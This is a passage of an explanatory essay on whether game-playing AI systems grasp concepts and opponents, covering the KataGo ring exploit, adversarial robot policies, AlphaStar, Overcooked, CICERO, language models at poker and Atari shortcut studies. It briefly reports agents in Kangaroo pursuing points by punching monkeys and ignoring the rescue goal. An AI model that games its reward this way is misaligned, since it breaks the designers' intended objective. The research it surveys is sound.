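The proof is longer for detectors that can look at points anywhere in the picture. Liu (2023) explains in *Reading Perceptrons* that the number of points some detector must examine grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points in the picture. This bound is weak for small pictures. On a rectangle of 100 by 11 points, the proof shows only that some detector must examine at least five. Minsky and Papert also showed that a small step-by-step program can solve the problem easily by moving around the picture, without ever having to remember more than two locations.

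The theorem applies to machines with one layer of detectors and a final vote, but a Go network has dozens of layers. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) notes that a stack of layers can reach a high order even if each unit has only a few inputs. Kirdin, Sidorov and Zolotykh (2022), in *Rosenblatt's first theorem and frugality of deep learning*, found that for one type of maze problem, the number of units needed grows exponentially with the size of the maze in a shallow network, but only with the square of the size in a deep one.

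In an online comment posted under his name, Minsky nevertheless conjectured, without proof, that a network without loops would need about as many layers as the picture has points. The conjecture is too pessimistic. A table can record, for every pair of points on a Go board, whether they are the same or joined in one step. Combining the table with itself gives the pairs joined by at most two steps, and repeating this raises the limit to four, then eight. Nine rounds cover 512 steps, more than the 361 points on the board. Each round takes a fixed number of layers and about 47 million combinations of three points, which requires many units but not an impossible number.

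The theorem therefore doesn't explain KataGo's error. Deciding whether stones are connected is also a different problem from counting their liberties. Marking a stone as part of a group twice changes nothing, but counting a liberty twice makes the total wrong. A network could correctly represent a ring as one group and still miscount its liberties as 24.

### Tracing paths and telling inside from outside

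A network may not learn from examples everything it could compute, and experiments with simple drawings show how large that gap can be. In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) built a test called Pathfinder. Each picture contains two long dashed curves, several shorter ones and two small circles. The task is to decide whether the circles lie at the ends of the same curve, which people find easy.

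After training on 900,000 pictures for each length of curve, networks with one layer for extracting features could handle curves of six dashes but did no better than chance on curves of nine or fourteen. A standard convolutional network handled all three lengths with 152 layers, but not with 18 or 50. A recurrent network designed for the study, which applied a single layer eight times in a row, also handled all three, with about a thousandth as many adjustable numbers as the 152-layer network. It had to apply the layer at least four times for the shortest curves and eight times for the longest. People likewise take longer when the ends of a curve are further apart.

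Pathfinder later became a standard test for networks that read a picture as one long row of pixels. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes a version with 1,024 pixels. A harder version, Path-X, has about 16,000. Vertically adjacent pixels in a Path-X picture are 128 places apart in the row, so the network has to learn even which pixels are neighbours.

Good results on Pathfinder do not show whether a network has learned a general method, because the training and test pictures come from the same generator. In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) tested for a general method by giving networks drawings that each contained one closed curve and asking which pixels lay inside it. There are more than 10^47 such curves on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, so a network can't memorise them.

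Two simple methods can determine whether a pixel is inside a curve, whatever the curve's shape. The first is to draw a straight line from the pixel to the edge of the picture and count how often it crosses the curve. An odd number means that the pixel is inside. The second is to colour inwards from the edge of the picture, stopping at the curve, so that only the inside stays blank. The researchers proved that networks of practical size can carry out either method exactly. They then trained several thousand networks on each set of drawings. The best designs got almost every picture right when the test curves were of the same type as the training curves, but they failed on other types. Even a network trained on both star-like shapes and spirals failed on a third type. Some of its units responded to details such as closely spaced parallel lines or the gap in the middle of a spiral, which help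 identify the inside of those particular shapes.

Recurrent networks did much better when the researchers trained them on pictures of only 14 or 18 pixels a side, then ran them for more steps on pictures of 42 by 42. These networks marked every pixel correctly in at least 80% of the pictures of each of three types, none of which they had trained on. The same kinds of network trained on full-sized pictures did so in less than 40% of the pictures of two of those types. The networks' step-by-step activity showed the colour spreading in from the edge and stopping at the curve.

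Minsky had also commented that there was no reason to expect the usual training method to work on networks with loops. It did work here, and the network found a general method that nobody had built into it. It probably helped that a recurrent network repeats the same calculation at every step, so what it learns about one stretch of a curve applies to the rest. In KataGo, each layer learns its own calculation. Nobody seems to have tested whether a recurrent Go network would judge rings better, and spreading a colour tolerates mistakes better than adding up a count does.

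### Does KataGo have the concept of a group?

KataGo's network has something that works like the concept of a group. After Wu cut a ring, the network could correctly evaluate the long, winding group that remained, with enemy stones still trapped behind it. It could not do this if it represented only stones and their immediate neighbours.

But the Go player's concept of a group applies to every shape. Stones joined along the lines belong together, and every empty point next to them counts once as a liberty. The judgments of KataGo's network match this rule on the shapes that occur in ordinary games but not on large rings, so the network is best described as having a concept of a group that holds only for common shapes. Wu's account of what the network computes instead is plausible but unconfirmed. According to a comment on the post where Wu explained his theory, researchers who looked into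 liberty counting in a Go network did not get very far.

People also judge most groups at a glance, and a player who has never seen a large ring might misjudge one. But that player can trace the stones with a finger back to the starting point and count each liberty once. KataGo can search through more moves, but it still uses the same network to judge whether the ring is safe.

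## Do self-play programs understand that they have an opponent?

When KataGo searches ahead, it uses its own network to choose the opponent's replies, so the simulated opponent shares the network's errors. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, it also gives a low rating to the moves an opponent would use to slowly surround the ring.

KataGo's network receives the position, the last few moves and the rules, but nothing about who is playing. The closest thing to a description of the opponent is a setting for handicap games, which makes KataGo play as if the other side were a copy of KataGo with less search. KataGo also has an output that predicts the opponent's next move, but Wang and colleagues explain that it is only there to speed up training and isn't used to choose moves. This output learned to predict KataGo's own moves, since the training games were self-play.

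The adversary's search, by contrast, uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The faster version predicts each reply without any look-ahead. The full version runs KataGo's whole search for each reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

Accurate prediction mattered a great deal for the passing trick. When KataGo had eight visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games with the full version of its prediction method and 15% with the version that used less compute. The full version didn't improve the ring attack in tests with up to 128 visits for KataGo. But the adversary doesn't recognise its opponent any more than KataGo does, since it predicts KataGo's moves even when it is playing a person.

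### Exploitability

In some games, a player can safely ignore who the opponent is. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side has a best average result that it can guarantee against any opponent, called the minimax value. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, and in these games an equilibrium strategy guarantees the minimax value. The exploitability of a strategy π is how much an opponent could gain beyond that value:

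E(π) = max u(τ, π) − v*

Here u(τ, π) is the average result for an opponent who plays strategy τ against π, the maximum is over all strategies τ, and v* is the opponent's result when both sides play perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because every reply wins as often as it loses. If the player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the best reply is to always play paper, which wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%. That reply averages 0.25 per round, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

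An equilibrium strategy protects against clever opponents but doesn't take full advantage of foolish ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who mixes the three moves evenly only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while a player who notices the habit can win every round.

Perfect play in Go doesn't require mixing moves at random, because nothing is hidden and the players take turns. A player in a winning position always has a move that keeps the win whatever the opponent does. No one can calculate KataGo's exploitability, because that would require finding the best possible counter-strategy, but any adversary's results give a lower bound. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players share the colours equally, perfect play averages 0. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95,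 out of a maximum of 1. The 72% win rate against KataGo with ten million visits gives a lower bound of 0.44, though that estimate rests on only 50 games.

### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

A simple form of self-play may not remove such weaknesses, even though the opponent improves along with the program and can exploit its mistakes. If each new version learns only to beat the previous one, the program can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, which Google DeepMind (2019) described as an agent "chasing its tail".

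An idealised form of self-play avoids this by having each new version play the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper. The third also plays paper, because that is the best reply to an even mix of rock and paper. The average is then one third rock and two thirds paper, against which scissors does as well as paper. Successive versions repeat the same choice in longer and longer runs, but the overall shares of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each, which is the equilibrium.

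The proof requires the best possible reply at every step, which a Go program doesn't have. The program improves its network gradually, using positions from its own games, so it may settle on a strategy that slightly different opponents can't beat but a very different one can. The ring attack fits this description. A copy of KataGo that played the first ten moves of the trap and then played normally would probably lose points, and training would discourage those ten moves.

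The adversary beats a version of KataGo that is stronger than any professional, but a novice beats the adversary. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an argument that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Another team used a similar attack on a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the program had 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this program played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

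### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

The method behind the KataGo attack comes from an experiment with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against networks that another team had produced by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner's network receives the positions of the blocker's joints as well as information about its own body. The victim networks had trained for at least 680 million time steps, and each adversary for 20 million.

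The adversarial blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground and lay there in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The team then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values from the start of a typical game.

| | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner receives the blocker's position | 47% | 86% |
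| Runner does not receive it | 78% | 1% |

The runner could reach the line with the adversary lying there, because it did so in 99% of games when it couldn't see the adversary. Extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner on average, since the reasoner can ignore it. A person who understood what a blocker is for would run past one that was lying on the ground. This runner had learned to adjust its movements to the joint positions of an ordinary blocker, and unusual positions disrupted its running.

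To beat this runner, the adversary had to find particular positions that disrupted it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough, since an opponent that exerted no force and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of these games. In a sumo game, where the first player to fall loses, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did.

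Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which won at least as often as the first. These also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. Tripping is closer to real blocking, so the retraining may have removed some of the runner's confusion. The robots are not experts at anything, and their poor balance makes them easy to upset. But hiding the opponent changes only what the runner sees, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the runner treated the blocker as someone trying to stop it.

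### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and armies in real time, hides most of the map from each player. A good player sends units to see which buildings the opponent has, works out which army is coming, and prepares for it. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster level in 2019. It learned first from human games and then by playing in a league of agents, some of which trained specifically to expose the others' weaknesses.

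*AlphaStar*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the program of that name was less of a strategist than its rank suggested. It controlled individual units superbly, but it carried out a few standard plans and reacted little to what its opponent was building. When it played the Zerg, one of the game's three factions, it relied on early attacks that an opponent who expected them could easily stop. The agents playing the other two factions had therefore never practised against a Zerg player who prepared for a long game, and they did worse against people who did. In one game, AlphaStar walled in its own units with its factories. It could have lifted the factories off the ground to let the units out, but it destroyed one and immediately began to rebuild it in the same place.

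A later version of AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four of five games. In the game it lost, it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. Another player at the same event reportedly won seven of ten games against it. There is evidence that AlphaStar looked for particular buildings early in the game, though it scouted less well than it fought.

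The post attributes AlphaStar's losses to a lack of causal reasoning, meaning thoughts of the form "if I did this, they could do that". The games don't establish this, because a gap in AlphaStar's practice opponents would also explain the losses. KataGo's network plays very well without search in positions it has never seen, so a network can respond sensibly to something new without working through the steps explicitly.

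In April 2019, OpenAI tested OpenAI Five, a program that controls a team of five in Dota 2, by letting anyone play against it for three days. The program had just beaten the world champions, and OpenAI already knew that an earlier bot for one-against-one games was exploitable. OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). One team beat it ten times.

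OpenAI's Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that no one had found the kind of easy exploit that works on ordinary game bots. This is good evidence that no simple trick beats the bots, although three days of games against people is a weaker test than training an adversary for millions of games. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that OpenAI had switched off learning, so teams could repeat whatever had worked. A human team that lost ten games to the same opponents would surely have changed how it played.

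### Does a strong player need a model of its opponent?

One reply is that a player close to equilibrium doesn't need to know whom it is playing. The best-known example is in poker, where Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. Pluribus computed its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, and it did not adjust to the habits of the people at the table. Its search allowed for opponents who might fold, call or raise more often than its basic strategy would, but it considered the same possibilities for every opponent.

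With more than two players, someone using an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average, so theory didn't guarantee Pluribus's success. DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego, a two-player board game in which each side hides the ranks of its pieces. Its training method is designed to move directly towards an equilibrium. DeepNash uses no search and no description of the particular opponent, yet it won 84% of its games against expert players online in 2022.

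DeepNash also learned to bluff, for example by chasing a strong piece with a weak one whose rank was still hidden. A player who never bluffs is predictable, so an equilibrium strategy in such a game has to include bluffs. A program can learn how often to bluff from wins and losses alone, so DeepNash's bluffs don't show that it reasons about what the other player believes.

The reply works for players that are near equilibrium, but the Go results show that a program can be stronger than every human without being near equilibrium. The reply therefore doesn't apply to KataGo. In poker too, strength has been a poor guide to how close a program is to equilibrium. In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling found that leading no-limit programs approximated an equilibrium very poorly, even though they had been designed to approach one.

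KataGo could have defended without a model of its opponent if it had evaluated the ring correctly, so the Go results don't show that it lost because it lacked one. Such a model matters most when a player misjudges the position, because the opponent's odd moves can then prompt the player to reassess it, but KataGo had no such warning.

### Self-play partners in Overcooked

The equilibrium defence applies only to competition. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program expects the human to play perfectly and chooses a branch that guarantees it 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program chooses a branch that is worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and both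 get 1. The program wrongly assumes perfect play in both games, but it scores less than it expected only in the cooperative one.

The team tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks must put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it, as many times as possible. The researchers recorded about 16 pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a simple network to imitate them. They then trained one set of agents by self-play and another set with the imitation network as their partner. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent.

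Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. Agents trained with the imitation network scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the best self-play method in the other two. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It waited for its human partner to take soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The humans did much of the adapting, by learning the agents' routes and keeping clear of them.

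OpenAI Five seems to be a counterexample, because it could play alongside people after training only with copies of itself. But Carroll and colleagues suspect that such mixed teams win through the program's individual skill and need little coordination.

The agent that trained with the imitation network didn't model its partner as an individual either. The network imitated roughly an average person and never changed, so the agent could not learn that people adapt. Carroll and colleagues considered whether training in a wide enough range of situations would work as well as human data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests a version of that idea by varying both the kitchens and the partners, which are self-play agents. In a study, 73 participants played with each type of agent in two of the original kitchens, and the agent trained this way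 coordinated better with them than agents from earlier methods did. A program can apparently become a better partner by learning to play with many kinds of partner, whether or not it infers any one partner's goals.

### Programs that predict people

Cowley (2016), in *How to advance general game playing artificial intelligence by player modelling*, argued that game programs would need a model of human players, because games are made for people. The chess program Maia, released in 2020 by researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft, comes close to having such a model. It uses an AlphaZero-style network, but it learned to predict human moves in millions of online games instead of learning to win. The researchers trained a separate version for each of nine rating levels. At its best, Maia predicts just over half of people's moves, more than much stronger chess programs do,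 and each version is most accurate for players near its own level.

So a program that is good at chess isn't necessarily good at predicting chess players. Maia even reproduces their typical mistakes, but it models players of a certain strength in general and doesn't infer what a particular opponent is planning. KataGo's developers have released a similar network for Go, which imitates human players of a chosen rank.

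Meta's CICERO (2022) had to deal with individuals. It plays Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Alliances matter, but promises aren't binding. Earlier programs that learned Diplomacy purely by self-play did badly among players with human habits.

CICERO starts with a network that predicts each player's move from the board and the messages so far. Its planning then shifts these predictions towards moves that would benefit the player, without going too far from what people actually do. In simplified form, the probability of a move a is

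π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is the probability that a human would choose the move, Q(a) is its expected value, and λ sets how closely the result follows human behaviour. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth one unit more. With λ = 0.5, the probability of B rises to 45%. With λ = 0.1, it is above 99.9%, which amounts to assuming that the player is perfectly rational. A very large λ leaves the human figures almost unchanged.

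CICERO chooses its own move against these predictions and writes messages that fit its plan. If a message changes what another player seems likely to do, the plan can change too. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. It comes closer than the other systems in this section to treating the other players as agents with aims of their own. Self-play alone had not provided the separate predictions for each player, which CICERO's designers built in, or the habits, which came from a large collection of human games.

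### Language models in strategic games

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people's plans and tricks, so they might bring to a game the knowledge of these that self-play leaves out. Google and the data-science platform Kaggle began testing this in 2025 with Game Arena, where language models play each other. *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, published by Chessdom, reports that OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess tournament by beating Grok 4–0 in the final. The standard of play was modest for chess programs, and Google acknowledged in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialised engines would beat every language model.

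In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them by discussion and voting. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf at the time. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), which comes from the company that built the models, reports that both models detected when a player's votes didn't match that player's claims and used this to win over teammates. KataGo never makes this kind of inference.

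Rankings in such games can mislead. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition with 944 language-model agents from 76 teams. In Secret Mafia, which is much like Werewolf, a few models made so many invalid moves that an agent could rise in the rankings by staying in the game while others made errors. The results were less distorted in Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields and can learn each other's habits over repeated rounds. Even so, the best systems in the competition repeatedly relied on structure that their designers had added around the language model.

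Poker allows a more exact measurement. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models each play 5,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em against a program that plays close to equilibrium. They measured the results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) and corrected them for luck.

| Player | Big blinds won or lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16 |
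| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −31 |
| Folds whenever it can't check | −65 |
| GPT-4 | −136 |

The models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but their explanations seemed to cover one hand at a time, leaving out which hands the opponent might hold and what the models' own bets gave away. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An attentive opponent could infer from such a raise that the model held a strong hand, and fold.

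The program they faced does not model its opponents, so it was not attentive in this way. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock breaks even against one who mixes the three moves evenly, although always playing rock has the maximum exploitability of 1. Similarly, the scores in the table reflect outright mistakes but not most of the predictable habits that an adaptive opponent could exploit. Provost and colleagues think the language models are probably highly exploitable for this reason. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* also found that most of the nine language models in a separate tournament, which o3 won, struggled with bluffing.

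### Which threats need an answer?

Go has its own small test of whether a player can see the position from the opponent's side. A move that leaves an enemy group with one liberty, called atari, threatens to capture the group. Often the opponent has to respond, so the attacker keeps the initiative, which players call sente. But if the threatened stones are worth little, the opponent can give them up and play a more valuable move elsewhere. To tell the two cases apart, the attacker has to judge how much the opponent would lose by ignoring the threat.

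In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (October 2026), Chen, Deng and Paullada built test positions around this distinction. They made 1,000 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one stone. On one board, a certain move makes a threat that the opponent must answer, while on the other it threatens nothing and wastes a turn. They added 500 positions in which the threat is real but the opponent does better to ignore it. KataGo, with 1,000 visits per move, supplied the reference values. In those 500 positions, it gave the player to move an average winning chance of 3.8% after the threat and 47.9% after a better move elsewhere.

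They tested LoGos, a language model for Go with about seven billion adjustable numbers, after training it further on Go terms and winning chances. It labelled the move correctly on both boards in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1%, it called the move atari on both, as if moving the stone had made no difference. Its accuracy in recognising real threats also fell as the threatened group grew, from 69.8% for two stones to 58% for five or more.

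The model was no better at judging which threats mattered. In positions where the opponent should ignore the threat, it clearly preferred one move to the other only 9% of the time, and in those cases it chose the right move 46.7% of the time. When it had called a move atari and had a clear preference for or against it, it favoured the move 73.1% of the time. LoGos seems to have learned that threats are usually good moves without learning to check whether the opponent needs to respond. Chen and colleagues tested only one small model and did not show that calling a move atari caused the model to favour it.

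The results don't apply to KataGo, which handles these positions by looking at what happens if the opponent answers the threat or plays elsewhere. The researchers also chose the positions using KataGo's own evaluations, so the positions could not have shown KataGo to be wrong. For this kind of question, a copy of KataGo is a good enough stand-in for the opponent, as long as the network judges the resulting positions correctly.

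## Do networks that play video games see objects?

A Go network receives the board as a list of stones, so its designers have already separated the stones from the background. A network that learns an Atari game gets only the screen image and the score, so if it treats the ball as an object, it must have learned to do so.

The Atari 2600 was a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s, and researchers use several dozen of its games as a standard test for learning programs. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, set the usual input format. Before each decision, the network receives the last four frames in shades of grey, at 84 by 84 pixels each. It needs several frames because a single one would not show which way a ball is moving. The input is 28,224 brightness values, none of them marked as part of a ball or a wall.

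For each joystick action a in a situation s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the points that will follow. Training pulls this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

In this formula, r is the number of points the action earned immediately, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The constant γ, usually 0.99, makes later points count for less. A one-point brick that the ball will hit 50 decisions from now adds about 0.6 to the estimate, since 0.99^50 ≈ 0.6. Points are the only feedback the network gets, and it learns to put the paddle under the ball because points tend to follow.

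DQN reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and destroyed many bricks. This strategy seems to require keeping track of the ball, the paddle and the wall. By 2020, a later DeepMind program had beaten the human reference score in all 57 games of the standard set.

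The paddle in Breakout always moves along the same row of the screen, so a network could score well by learning which action to take for each pattern of pixels. Such a network might fail if the paddle were one row higher. Researchers can check this by changing the game slightly.

### Early tests on Breakout and Amidar

In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained a network on Breakout, then moved the paddle up by a few pixels or put a wall in the middle of the screen. A person would adjust within seconds. Without further training, the network lost most of its score. Another version that was also given the objects' locations did poorly too.

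The team's own program, the Schema Network, kept most of its score. It learned rules about objects, for example that a ball moving towards a wall next to it will bounce, and used them to plan its moves. The same rules apply wherever the paddle is. However, the researchers supplied the objects, so the program never had to find them in the picture.

A year later, Sam Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar, a game in which the player paints the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies, so they could change one thing at a time. Their trained network often did much worse after changes as small as removing one enemy, which should make the game easier.

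These tests showed that the networks relied on something the changes had disturbed, and another team later identified what it was in Pong.

### The Pong shortcut

Pong is a simple form of table tennis. The learning program moves one paddle up and down, and a routine built into the game moves the other paddle, which researchers call the enemy. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the program's final margin ranges from −21 to +21.

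Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built agents whose decisions a person can follow (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Each agent receives a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours instead of pixels. It calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, then uses a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to pick an action. The team read the tree for Pong and found that the agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

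The agent won anyway, by about 17 points a game, because the enemy's paddle follows the ball's height with a short delay. The researchers recorded the positions in every tenth frame of 100,000 frames of random play, and the correlation between the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle was 0.996.

The correlation leaves a fraction 1 − r² = 0.008 of the variation in the ball's height unexplained. A guess of the ball's height based on the enemy's paddle would therefore typically be off by √0.008, or 9%, of the height's standard deviation. If the ball is equally often at every height of a court 156 pixels tall, that standard deviation is about 45 pixels, so the typical error is about 4 pixels. The player's paddle extends 8 pixels above and below its centre, so a player who centred it on the guessed height would still hit the ball nearly every time.

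The score therefore gives the agent almost no reason to follow the ball instead of the enemy's paddle. The paddle may even be easier to learn from, because the ball flickers on the screen.

To break the link, researchers can make the enemy stop moving once it has returned the ball. Suppose it hits the ball at height 60, and the ball reaches the other side at height 140:

| | Enemy's paddle when the ball arrives | Player who follows the ball | Player who follows the enemy |
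|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong | about 136 | moves to 140 and hits | moves to 136 and hits |
| Enemy stops after its shot | 60 | moves to 140 and hits | moves to 60 and misses by 80 pixels |

Stopping the enemy ought to make the game easier, because the enemy is then often out of place for its next shot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this change on agents trained from pixels with six different methods. Five went from winning to losing by at least 13 points. DQN's average result, for example, fell from +19 to −15. The result for IMPALA, a method with a more complex network, fell only from +9 to +6.

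Delfosse and colleagues had also made the enemy invisible while it went on playing. Both their own agent and ordinary pixel networks dropped to the level of random play, but any unfamiliar picture might confuse a network. The test with the stopped enemy is less open to this objection, because the ball and both paddles stay on the screen and look the same.

Importance maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player that understood the game, but such maps don't show how the network uses each part. The pixel networks have no decision tree to read, so the only evidence that they use the same shortcut is how they fail.

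Delfosse and colleagues easily repaired the object-based agent by removing the enemy from its list of objects and retraining it. It scored 17.5 points on average, up from 17.2, and could now also play against an invisible enemy.

The agent failed because it followed the wrong object, the enemy's paddle instead of the ball, and nothing in its training games exposed the mistake. It could still tell the two apart, since it had to do so to line up its own paddle with the enemy's.

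### Easier games, lower scores

A network may fail on a changed game simply because the new version is harder. Blüml and colleagues avoided this problem by making games easier, or by changing only how they looked. They made more than 224 variations of 33 games by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game was running, and tested agents on 17 of the games. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 38 days of play. The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes for DQN, IMPALA and PPO, another common method.

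| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player's boxer coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Amidar: player looks like a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
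| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Breakout, PPO's score depended heavily on which objects changed colour. When the researchers coloured all the bricks red but left the paddle and ball unchanged, PPO scored 413, slightly more than in the original game. Its network could ignore the colour of the bricks but not that of the paddle and ball, so it did not treat all pixels alike. This is evidence against the claim in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) that neural networks cannot detect the objects in a picture because they give every pixel equal weight. However, the network seems to have recognised the paddle and ball by their brightness, since changing an object's colour alters only its brightness in a grey picture. A person would still recognise a recoloured paddle by what it does.

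The result in Kangaroo has a different explanation. The player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points than the rescue. Without monkeys, such an agent has nothing to punch and no habit of climbing. It may see the platforms and the joey perfectly well, but it learned to pursue the score, which did not match the designers' goal.

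To see how people cope, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 participants online and gave each of them one of 15 games. The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for another 15. The researchers calculated the change in performance as

C = [(M₂ − R₂) − (M₁ − R₁)] / |M₁ − R₁|

where M₁ and M₂ are a player's scores on the original and changed games, and R₁ and R₂ are the scores of random play. A player who was 100 points better than random play and is now 40 points better has a change of −60%. A fall to the level of random play gives −100%.

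People improved in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. IMPALA handled the changes better than the other pixel-trained agents, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

People had one advantage in this comparison, because they could keep learning while playing the changed game and the networks could not. The comparison also measures each player only against their own earlier score. IMPALA still averaged above human expert level on the changed games. So these figures are evidence about what the networks learned from the original games, not about who plays better.

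### What people bring to a new game

People also start with an advantage, because they have spent years handling objects before they see a video game. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this helps. They made a simple game with ladders, enemies and a key, then redrew it in several ways. In some versions, plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable pictures. In others, things with the same function no longer looked alike, or the background hid which parts of the screen were objects.

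People needed about two minutes to finish the original game, but more than twenty when the researchers had removed enough of these clues. Knowing what a particular thing, such as a key, is for mattered less than general assumptions, such as that objects are important and that similar-looking things behave alike. A learning program took about as long on several of the redrawn versions as on the original, because it started with none of this knowledge.

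Brenden Lake and colleagues pointed out this difference in 2017, using the game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After about 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester who had practised for two hours. Later versions of DQN came close to the tester's score, but only after hundreds of hours of play. The gap in learning speed has since narrowed. In 2021 EfficientZero beat the human reference score in the median game of a set of 26, after two hours of play per game.

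Lake and colleagues also argued that people can pursue new goals in a game without more practice. Someone who can play Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, finish as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or die as quickly as possible, because what they know about floes and igloos is useful for any of these goals. DQN estimates only the usual score, so it would have to train again for each new goal, even if it learned to play for the usual score faster.

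### Would different training help?

Defenders of these networks can reply that the tests measure something training never rewarded. If following the ball and following the enemy's paddle lead to the same moves in every training game, they earn the same score, and no amount of training on that game will favor one over the other. By this argument, the failures come from the training games, and a network trained on varied games would learn about the right objects.

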